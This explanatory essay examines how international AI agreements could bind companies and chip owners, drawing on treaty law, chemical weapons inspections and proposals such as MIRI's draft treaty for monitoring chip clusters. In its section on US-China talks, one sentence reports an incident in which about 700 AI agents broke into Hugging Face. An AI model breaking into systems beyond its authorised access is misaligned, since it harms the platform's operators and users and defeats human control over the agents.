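# How an international AI agreement could bind private companies and the owners of AI chips

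## Why a treaty does not bind a company directly

In an international AI agreement, governments accept common rules on the development or use of advanced AI, usually with some way to check that the others comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes two such rules among its examples. One might cap the number of arithmetic steps in a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Another might require developers to test how far a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with the risk before releasing the model widely. The paper also gives the usual reason for several countries to share such rules, which is that a state that holds back alone may put itself at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger.

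Training a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Companies own most of those chips and nearly all of the models, but treaties bind states. An agreement's effect on a particular training run therefore depends on what each government can make companies do, and on whether it chooses to.

A state that joins an agreement and accepts its obligations becomes a Party to it, and it owes those obligations to the other Parties. A company is not a Party and in general owes the other governments nothing under the treaty. A Party usually gives companies duties through implementing legislation, the domestic law that turns its treaty duties into duties of people and companies. Suppose a treaty obliges each Party to ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction trains a model above a certain size without giving notice. Country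 A passes a statute that requires notice, sets fines, and creates a national authority, the domestic body that collects companies' declarations and deals with the international inspectorate (the body that checks whether Parties and their firms comply). The chemical weapons regime works roughly like this. An AI developer (a company or other body that trains models) that trains such a model without giving notice breaks A's statute but not the treaty. If A knows and does nothing, A breaches the treaty, and the other Parties have a complaint against A rather than against the firm, although separate rules determine when a firm's act counts as the state's own.

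A licence can also bind a company where a statute already lets the government require one, because a government that can refuse a licence can usually attach conditions to it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia, the American chip designer, can sell its H200 processor to Chinese buyers only under a US licence. The remaining route is a private contract. A company that rents out chips can require its customers to report large training runs or admit an auditor, even if they are in a country that has not joined any agreement. But normally only the other party to a contract can enforce it, and a chip owner may prefer not to enforce it against a good customer.

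International law generally addresses only states. The exceptions include human rights law and international criminal law, which came to regulate individuals' conduct in some circumstances during the twentieth century (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report). No comparable body of law covers the training of AI models.

The one binding international treaty on AI follows the ordinary pattern of binding states rather than companies directly. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit how powerful a model anyone may train, but it asks each Party to say how it will handle private firms. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine opted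 for "other appropriate measures" (Dutch government treaty database, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*). The EU, whose ratification on 15 May 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) announced, attached its own declaration on the point. Even Norway's declaration, which is more demanding than Ukraine's, is a promise to other states, so a company in Oslo must still look to Norwegian law for its obligations.

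### Why American courts wait for Congress

International law lets each country decide how a treaty takes effect in its own legal system. The American rule matters here because the United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models. It comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between countries, held that the United States had violated a treaty on consular relations by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their rights under it. It also held that the prisoners were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences, regardless of US states' procedural rules. Texas had sentenced one of them, José Ernesto Medellín, to death. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum saying the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the judgment. The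 Texas court still dismissed Medellín's application, and the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three.

All sides agreed that the judgment bound the United States internationally, but they disagreed about whether a court in Texas had to apply it. A treaty becomes domestic law on ratification only if it is "self-executing", meaning that its terms convey an intention that it should operate without further legislation and that the United States ratified it on that basis. Otherwise it needs a statute. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the tribunal's decisions, and the majority read this as a commitment to future action by the political branches. It found support in the Charter's remedy for non-compliance, which is a diplomatic one, referral to the Security Council. The three dissenting justices would have treated the judgment as enforceable without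 further legislation. The majority also rejected Bush's memorandum as a basis for enforcing the judgment, because the President cannot turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law without Congress.

An AI agreement is likely to consist largely of undertakings of this sort ("each Party shall adopt the measures necessary to ensure..."), and under the reasoning in *Medellín* an American court would not enforce those against a chip company. Drafters could try self-executing language, but it would probably achieve little, because oversight needs money for inspections and penalties for concealment. Mulligan reports that lower courts have held that a treaty cannot spend federal money by itself, and have suggested that it cannot create criminal liability either, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on this.

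A full American commitment would therefore require two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and then both houses to pass an ordinary statute. Presidents often avoid the Senate vote by concluding executive agreements, which still bind the United States internationally. The statute is harder to avoid, except where existing law already gives the President the power to issue the necessary orders. Congress's authority to pass such a statute looks solid. Under *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision about migratory birds, Congress may implement a valid treaty even on matters that the Constitution would otherwise leave to the states. Some judges and scholars have attacked that decision, but the Supreme Court has not overturned it.

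If Congress does not pass a law to implement a treaty, the United States is still bound by it and is in default towards the other Parties. Between ratification and the passage of that law, the United States could therefore be in breach of an AI treaty because of what American firms are doing, even though the firms are breaking no law. The same situation can arise again later, because a newer federal statute overrides an older treaty in American courts.

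### One training run, three governments

So far, "the company" has meant a single firm under a single government, but several companies may be involved in one training run. The chip owner is the person, company or public body that holds title to the chips. A data centre operator runs the building, including its power and cooling. A cloud provider rents out computing power on chips it owns or operates, and the AI developer may be its customer. The host state is the state where the building stands. One large firm can fill most of these roles in its home country, which makes responsibilities fairly easy to sort out. It is harder when the roles fall in different countries.

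A developer from country A might train a model on chips owned by a cloud provider from country B, in a data centre that a local operator runs in country C. As a rule, a state may regulate what happens on its own territory and what its nationals do abroad, but it may not send its officials to act on another state's territory without that state's consent. Roughly, then, A may regulate the developer, B may regulate the cloud provider, and C may regulate what happens in the data centre, but A and B need C's consent to send officials there.

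| State | Whom it can command | What it can order | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, home of the AI developer | The developer, its directors and its staff in A | Declare the run, test the model, stop training, produce records | Enter the data centre or disconnect the chips |
| B, home of the chip owner | The cloud provider that owns the chips | Name the customer, end the rental, write inspection terms into future contracts | Enter the data centre or question the developer's staff in A |
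| C, host state | The operator, and anyone or anything on its territory | Admit inspectors, seal or seize the chips, cut off the power | Question managers in A, or recover a model after someone has copied it abroad |

If all three states are Parties, these powers fit together fairly well, although the inspectorate may receive three partial declarations (a training run from A, a stock of chips from B, a building from C) and will need a way to tell that they describe the same thing. If only C joins, it can shut the run down, but the developer can move its work to a data centre in a country that has stayed out. If only A joins, it can forbid the run and punish the firm afterwards, but it must rely on the developer's word about what happens on the chips unless B or C helps. B is in some ways the most awkward case. It can order its cloud provider to cut off the customer remotely, which may not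 need anyone's permission. But if it orders the provider to disclose the customer's data and C's secrecy law forbids this, the provider will break one law or the other.

If the firm from B holds its chips through a subsidiary registered in C, the legal owner of the chips is a company of C. B can control that company only by giving orders to its parent.

The example leaves out the state that controls the chip supply, which may be a fourth country. The United States is trying to use its control over supply. On 16 November 2026, its Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Here a fourth government is acting on the three-country arrangement without a treaty.

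### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding international agreement on frontier AI exists. The closest the two leading powers, the United States and China, have come is a set of understandings reached between September and November 2026. The documents can be misread because the US administration now calls all AI, not just especially advanced systems, "super intelligence", or SI. President Donald Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake".

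*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that after a summit in Washington in late September, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), is nearly identical but uses "AI" throughout. Neither passage puts any obligation on a company, and under Mulligan's classification both texts look most like a non-binding instrument, which may carry political weight but creates no legal duty even for the two governments.

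By mid-November the incident channel was not yet operational, and communication still ran mostly through direct contact between senior officials, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA (2026). Even a working channel might not be enough. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the plan's weaknesses, which seems right because a government can warn its rival only about what it knows. The July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside a company.

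Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The agreement appears to concern decisions by armed forces, so it would not apply to commercial training runs even if it were written down. Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his administration has relied at home on a voluntary accord with leading firms. At the start of December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting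 of the year.

There is no treaty text to interpret, so the debate over how to bind firms is about how to design an agreement, and four views dominate it. The most traditional is that an agreement should bind states and leave each Party to legislate for the firms under its jurisdiction. A second view is that the chips themselves should be continuously monitored, whoever owns or rents them. A third would make access to chips, cloud computing and markets conditional on accepting oversight, so that firms and governments join to avoid losing that access. The fourth is that governments should not compel firms at all and should rely on their voluntary commitments.

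## Binding states and letting each one legislate for its firms

The argument for having each government regulate its own firms is that an international body would need that government's help anyway to search a building, fine a company or imprison a director. Governments also give up less under such a treaty than under the alternatives, because no foreign body gives orders to their firms and their own courts still decide when an inspector may enter against the owner's wishes.

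The arrangement also has a long record under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997 and bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. International inspectors have been visiting private chemical plants under the convention for more than a quarter of a century. In *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, Brock (2000) called it the first arms control treaty to directly affect a substantial part of American industry, with more than 300 companies involved. Brock was an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

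### From the treaty to a private plant

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each Party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal law. Each Party must also extend that criminal law to its nationals abroad, but only if they are "natural persons", meaning human beings and not companies. If an AI treaty copied this clause, a government would have to punish its citizens for working on a forbidden training run in a country that had not joined, but would have no duty to punish the company that employed them.

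Each Party must also choose a national authority and tell the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), what laws it has passed. According to the OPCW, the authority can be one or two people inside a ministry in a country with little chemical industry, or a separate agency in a country with a lot. The United States gave the job to the State Department. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says several ministries do the job jointly, with further arrangements at local level.

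Companies report to their government, which passes the reports to the OPCW. How much they report, and how often inspectors visit, depends on the chemical. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no commercial use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have commercial uses but are not produced on a large scale. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals have significant commercial uses, and a final category covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals such as acetone. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 facilities open to inspection in 80 countries.

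| Category | Facilities open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other organic chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At that rate an ordinary organic chemical plant can expect a visit about once in 32 years, so the deterrent to cheating there is mostly the chance of an inspection. The 200 inspections in 2024 were fewer than the 241 a year that the OPCW carried out before the pandemic. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 they recommended adding information to the declaration. The trade figures look worse, with discrepancies in the declarations for 567 of 807 large transfers of listed chemicals between Parties. Most of these are probably bookkeeping errors, but with mismatches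 in 70% of large transfers, officials would struggle to notice a diverted shipment.

In a routine inspection, inspectors check a plant against its declaration. Undeclared plants are never selected for these inspections. The convention allows challenge inspections for such cases, but no Party requested one in 2024.

### What the United States did with the convention

The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 but submitted its first industry declarations, due that July, almost three years late. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*, President Bill Clinton signed the implementing legislation in October 1998, a June 1999 executive order directed agencies to write rules, and the Commerce Department issued its rules on 30 December 1999. The department could not have issued them before Congress acted. Its notice in the Federal Register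 (1999) cites the 1998 statute, not the treaty, as the authority for making companies file declarations and admit inspectors.

OPCW inspectors first entered an American industrial site in May 2000. By then, according to the Commerce Department official Roger Majak (*Testimony of The Honorable R. Roger Majak*), they had visited more than 230 sites in the other 136 member countries. The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999. When it found that it could not, it moved some of those inspections to other countries, whose governments resented the extra burden on their industries.

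Companies complied after the rules took effect. Majak reported 3,076 declarations and export reports within months, and Goldman, another Commerce official, counted 35 inspections by 2002. By February 2006 BIS, the Commerce bureau in charge, had sent the OPCW about 7,400 declarations and amendments.

The inspection procedure in the US *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* is the part of the statute most worth copying. When the OPCW selects a plant for a routine inspection, the State Department must send the owner written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The government then asks for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government applies to a federal judge for a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The judge must promptly grant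 an administrative warrant if the government shows that the convention covers the plant and that the OPCW selected it properly. The government doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing to get this warrant, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant and probable cause.

Obstructing an authorised inspection can cost a company up to $25,000 a day, and failing to keep records or file reports up to $5,000 per violation. Anyone who knowingly does either can also go to prison for up to a year. The Act punishes making or using a chemical weapon far more heavily, with any term of years, or with life imprisonment or death if somebody dies. The inspection fines are too small for an AI statute to copy. A company that spends billions on computing could easily pay $25,000 a day throughout a training run, so the statute would need much bigger fines or a power to stop the run.

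Congress took particular care to protect trade secrets. Unless the convention requires it, inspectors may not look at financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data. An FBI agent must accompany every team, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, which reassures owners that an arms control visit will not lead to a pollution case. If an inspector leaks a secret, the company can sue the US government for compensation. Once the company has made an initial case, the government has to disprove it.

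Companies also took steps to protect their secrets. Brock interviewed the first seven that inspectors visited. One had moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom, another had covered the labels on its pipes, and a third had made sure every control-room screen showed something harmless before the inspectors came in. All seven believed that they had kept their secrets while satisfying the inspectors. They reported costs of between $6,000 and $107,000, which the GAO did not audit. Seven companies in the first few months is a small sample, but their experience is evidence against the fear that inspection necessarily means industrial espionage.

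Other provisions protect the United States but weaken the treaty. A judge may not grant a warrant if it would bring the year's routine inspections of Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemical plants above 20. Samples taken in the United States may not go to a laboratory abroad. The president may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the convention's supporters called such sections "treaty-breaking". They argued that the ban on exporting samples undermined confidence in the results, and that other governments could use the American provisions as an excuse to adopt their own.

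### How far an implementing law reaches

The Act's criminal ban covers almost any chemical that can kill or injure, unless the person holding it has a purpose that the Act permits. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court had to decide whether to read the ban that broadly. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had learned that her husband was the father of her friend's unborn child. Over several months she spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front-door knob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

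All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction on the chemical weapons charges, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that the Constitution leaves ordinary local crime mostly to the states, so courts should not read a federal statute as taking it over unless Congress has clearly said so. He found no such clear statement in the 1998 Act. Justice Antonin Scalia thought that the Act clearly covered Bond, but that a treaty alone could not give Congress the power to go that far. His view would have undone *Missouri v. Holland*, the 1920 decision on Congress's power to implement treaties, but the majority left that decision in place.

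*Bond* poses little danger to a law on frontier training runs, which are expensive, depend on chips and customers from many places, and look nothing like a quarrel between neighbours. An AI treaty that covered every harmful use of a model by anybody would be more vulnerable, because a court might interpret the statute implementing it narrowly, as in *Bond*.

### The nuclear precedent and its security exclusion

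American practice on nuclear inspections is less encouraging. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been hiding a nuclear weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places. The United States signed its version in 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed an implementing law in 2006, and it took effect in January 2009. The United States had breached the chemical convention by joining before it passed the necessary law. It avoided a breach this time by legislating first, but the protocol did not bind it until more than ten years after it signed.

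The American version also contains a national security exclusion, which lets the United States keep inspectors away from activities with direct national security significance and from the associated places and information. The United States decides for itself what qualifies. States without nuclear weapons get no such exclusion and may only manage inspectors' access, for instance by shrouding sensitive equipment.

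The security exclusion does limited damage in the nuclear case. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so keeping inspectors out of an American weapons laboratory hides nothing that the treaty forbids. The president's power to refuse a chemical inspection is harder to defend, since no Party may have chemical weapons and a refusal could conceal a violation. An agreement that capped everyone's training runs would have the same problem. AI companies also sell to armed forces as well as the public and may serve both from the same data centre, a difficulty that chemical inspectors seldom meet. If the United States and China each kept a security exclusion, either could move a forbidden run to an excluded site.

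### An International AI Agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is the most developed application of this model to AI. It begins with national laws covering training runs above a threshold, around 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps) at the time. A company planning such a run would first have to notify its government, and later to submit a risk assessment that a regulator might have to approve. It would also have to meet security standards to prevent theft of the model. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres and eventually inspect the centres themselves. Regulators could block the release of a finished model that failed its safety tests.

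An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national regimes. It would set common standards, check that states and companies follow them, and promote research and the sharing of benefits, a combination of roles that Belfield takes from the IAEA. The agency would develop in stages. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would first run their own evaluations, then share methods through their international network. Governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and inspections of data centres would come last.

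Proposals differ on how much the agency itself should inspect. The International AI Organisation proposed by the Oxford political scientist Robert Trager and others would certify whole jurisdictions, much as aviation's international body audits national regulators. Belfield's agency would inspect particular firms and computing clusters, although Belfield treats the difference as one of degree. Certification is cheaper and less intrusive, but it shows other governments only that a country has a competent regulator. Governments that suspect the regulator of protecting its own firms will want the agency to inspect the data centres itself.

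Belfield also answers two objections to the IAEA analogy. The first is that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of training one, which needs vast numbers of chips and enormous amounts of electricity. The second is that governments disagree about the danger. Belfield replies that major states already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will produce evidence on the remaining disagreements. The first reply is stronger, because tests can narrow a disagreement about what a model can do but will not settle how much risk a government should accept to stay ahead of a rival.

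When Belfield wrote in 2024, an American executive order required companies to report large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, removing some of the support for the plan. Belfield also thought an agency of US allies without China was more likely than one that included it, because of general antagonism, Chinese anger at chip export controls, and fears of espionage. That would leave out one of the two countries whose compliance matters most.

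Inspectors would also need a way to check what data centres are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, that states could not verify rules on data centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious effort. States would have to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a jointly checked facility that could examine sensitive computations without revealing them. An AI agreement could therefore adopt the legal half of the chemical model fairly soon, but inspections would have to wait for technology that does not yet exist at scale.

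### Where AI differs from chemicals

The OPCW has more than 5,000 plants to choose from, while Belfield expected an international AI regime to concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Inspectors could therefore visit every major training site each year, or stay there, instead of choosing sites at random. Belfield admits that the scheme would be much less attractive if developers learned to train across scattered sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that they will, with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must cover small data centres as well as large ones. In that case inspectors would still be dealing with only a few companies but would have many more sites to cover, which would make their task more like the OPCW's.

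The Chemical Weapons Convention required companies to prove that they were not making weapons such as sarin, which hardly any of them had a commercial reason to make. A limit on frontier training would require AI companies to give up or delay the product they most want to sell, so they would have much more reason to lobby against the implementing law and look for gaps in it.

AI may also change faster than states can implement a treaty. The United States issued its chemical rules about 32 months after ratifying the chemical convention, and inspectors first visited a plant about five months later. Belfield describes frontier AI as moving in large jumps every one to two years, and companies now release new models every few months. A law could therefore set its threshold for one generation of models, and the first inspection could come two or three generations later. Congress could reduce this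 problem by leaving the threshold out of the statute and giving a regulator the power to adjust it. The Parties could also update it by a simplified procedure, as the chemical convention allows for its lists of chemicals, though they would still have to agree in time.

Secrecy is the hardest difference to deal with. A chemical company could cover its pipes because inspectors only needed to know whether the plant matched its declaration and whether certain substances were absent, and a sample could often settle that. Inspectors can't tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it. They would need evidence such as training code, data and records of the run, which may be the company's most valuable property and which an inspector could copy and take away. The 1998 Act normally keeps inspectors away from research data, which would include much of this evidence.

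Brock was addressing a subcommittee on whether a planned inspection regime for biological weapons could work the same way, and warned that a single drug sample might reveal enough to give a competitor an advantage. Pharmaceutical companies lobbied against the regime for this reason, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In this respect, AI companies are more like drug makers than acetone producers. Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips for tampering with their monitoring features, without looking at what the chips are computing. This protects secrets, but it makes the inspections dependent on how well the monitoring works.

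### Late and uneven laws

Critics of this route object that states don't all pass the required laws when a treaty takes effect. The GAO found that by 2003 fewer than 40% of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 158 members had comprehensive laws. By July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of 193 parties had reported some implementing legislation, including 130 with laws covering all the basic measures. The other 27 had passed nothing or had not reported it, and only nine of them replied to the OPCW's latest request for information. Non-governmental organisations noted in a statement to the OPCW (2025) that the total of 166 was only two higher than a year earlier. These figures rely on governments' own reports, and some of the laws may have nobody to enforce them.

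Defenders of the route answer that the trend is upward, even if the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Of the 193 Parties, 192 now have a national authority, and the OPCW reviews draft laws and trains officials for governments that ask. Some gaps also matter less than others. The OPCW's basic measures are the minimum for a country with no declarable chemical plants, and only 80 countries have any plant open to inspection. Frontier AI training is concentrated in far fewer countries, so an AI agreement could begin with a handful of well-prepared governments. States can also legislate in time. The United Kingdom passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before the convention took effect, and the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* records that the country met all the international deadlines for its declarations.

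Belfield adds that international regimes normally grow slowly. The IAEA started in 1957 with limited safeguards and took about thirteen years to reach its model agreement on inspections. Once some countries have rules, Belfield expects them to press the others to close loopholes so that no country gains from weaker rules. A government could speed this up by making chips available only to countries with approved regimes, which is a different way of binding firms.

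These answers deal better with unevenness than with delay. If a small country without data centres takes ten years to pass its law, the delay does little harm until somebody builds a data centre there. But the delay that upset the OPCW's inspection plans came from the United States, which is home to most frontier developers and whose president now prefers voluntary commitments to legislation. An agreement could guard against a repeat by taking effect only when the main Parties have passed their laws, but this may mean waiting ten years, as it did with the Additional Protocol.

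## Putting the chips themselves under monitoring

A law addressed to AI companies has to cover them wherever they train. A developer can train through a foreign subsidiary, switch cloud providers or sell its chips to a partner, and any of these moves may put the next training run under a different government. Chips are easier to keep track of, because each one is in a building where the local government can send inspectors. In the earlier three-country example, a rule attached to the chips would need action only from C, where the data centre is, regardless of who owned or rented them.

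Monitoring can also stop a violation while it is happening. A fine comes after a company has trained a forbidden model, when copies may already be abroad, but an inspector who sees a forbidden run begin can have someone cut the power. The chips also come from only a few companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

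Their paper contains a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles. The four lead writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose members think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a halt, possibly lasting decades, in progress towards superintelligence. MIRI accepts that neither government is ready to sign it. But a government that wanted a much looser limit on AI could monitor chips in the same way, so the case for monitoring them does not depend entirely on MIRI's view of the danger. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing AI agreements, and MIRI's is the only one that would gather existing chips into monitored facilities.

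The draft is still an agreement between states. Each Party promises to ensure that chips in its jurisdiction are in monitored facilities, so each would need implementing legislation to make owners comply, which can cause delays.

### What a chip owner would have to do

The duties apply to a covered chip cluster, which the draft defines as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if somebody has networked them to work on a task together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The threshold would exclude home computers and games consoles, but it would cover start-ups and university departments as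 well as large technology companies.

If a university has 64 H100s in its basement, its government must enter them in a register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The register records the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and the government must update it at least every 90 days. By the same deadline, the chips must be in a facility that the government has declared to the inspectorate, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body. If the university later wants to sell the chips or move them to another city, the government must give 14 days' notice and wait for the inspectorate's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until the inspectorate certifies its destruction, so the university can't throw it away or sell it for parts.

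The university would still own its chips. MIRI's commentary says governments need not take ownership, although it adds that the United States could use its constitutional power to take private property in return for compensation. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay in place and in private hands once they have security and monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. MIRI does not think this is very onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. That is fair for most research, but a hospital or a defence contractor may keep its chips on its own premises precisely so that its data never leaves.

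Articles IV and VII limit what owners may do with the chips. Anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without asking. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government must report the run in advance and show the inspectorate the code and the data. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the inspectorate grants an exemption, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Owners may keep running existing models for their customers, which is how they make money from many of their chips.

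Inspectors would check all this continuously, using their own observations, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and eventually mechanisms built into the chips. If the inspectorate decides it cannot tell whether a facility is obeying the rules, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This is the harshest provision for owners, who could lose the use of their chips without breaking any rule, because the inspectors' methods were inadequate.

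Under Article VI, the inspectorate would follow each new chip from the factory to its installation in a monitored facility, and production would stop at any factory it could not monitor. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, belongs to few international treaties, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections through a special arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

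### Why the line is at 16 chips

The threshold comes from a calculation of how long a small cluster would take to train a forbidden model. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second when it stores numbers in 16 bits, and about twice as many when it uses 8. MIRI assumes 8-bit numbers and a chip that achieves half its theoretical speed in practice. The doubling and the halving cancel out, so each chip contributes about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 16 of them contribute about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Then:

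- 10²² FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 63 million seconds, or two years.

An owner who stays just under the line could therefore exceed the reporting threshold after about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. MIRI thinks few people would try. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in less than three hours.

The two-year figure offers limited reassurance because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. MIRI cites an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²², which 16 H100s could supply in 27 days. MIRI therefore proposes also restricting research into more efficient training, under Article VIII, and letting the inspectorate lower the 16-chip threshold,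 perhaps to eight.

The same trend has already weakened the 10²⁴ limit. MIRI set it slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025. At a threefold improvement each year, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would produce a model about as good as one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, and therefore better than DeepSeek-V3. Governments that adopted the draft today would have to lower the limit to get the protection that MIRI intended.

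Other proposals allow much bigger training runs. Three of the others in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a ban, one at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷. Of the two with the higher limit, one requires licences from a computing capacity of roughly 100 H100s and the other from roughly 1,000. Higher thresholds would not affect most universities and would give inspectors fewer sites to watch. They would also permit the kind of model that MIRI wants to prevent, so the choice of threshold depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks those models are.

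### Finding the chips and moving them

An appendix to the draft describes how a government would bring its domestic chips under monitoring. It would start with the largest clusters, which could break the limit fastest and are easiest to find. The times below are for the smallest cluster in each row.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most useful tools for the home government |
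|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellite images, interviews |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, paid storage and buy-back, sting operations, black market monitoring |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | Compulsory reporting, paid storage and buy-back, sting operations, black market monitoring |

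On the first day, officials would go to the big data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, and every owner above the threshold would have to report its holdings. The government would then compare the reports with the sales records of chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. These records could cover most of the stock. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. However, knowing who owns a chip does not always show which building it is in, and deliberately hidden chips are much harder to find.

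For small clusters, MIRI's proposal relies more on financial incentives. A government could buy the chips, or let owners keep them and offer benefits such as subsidised electricity in a monitored facility. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret. MIRI thinks these programmes could account for a large part of the domestic effort. This seems plausible, because a start-up with 30 ageing chips has little reason to risk prosecution if it can sell them to the state at a decent price.

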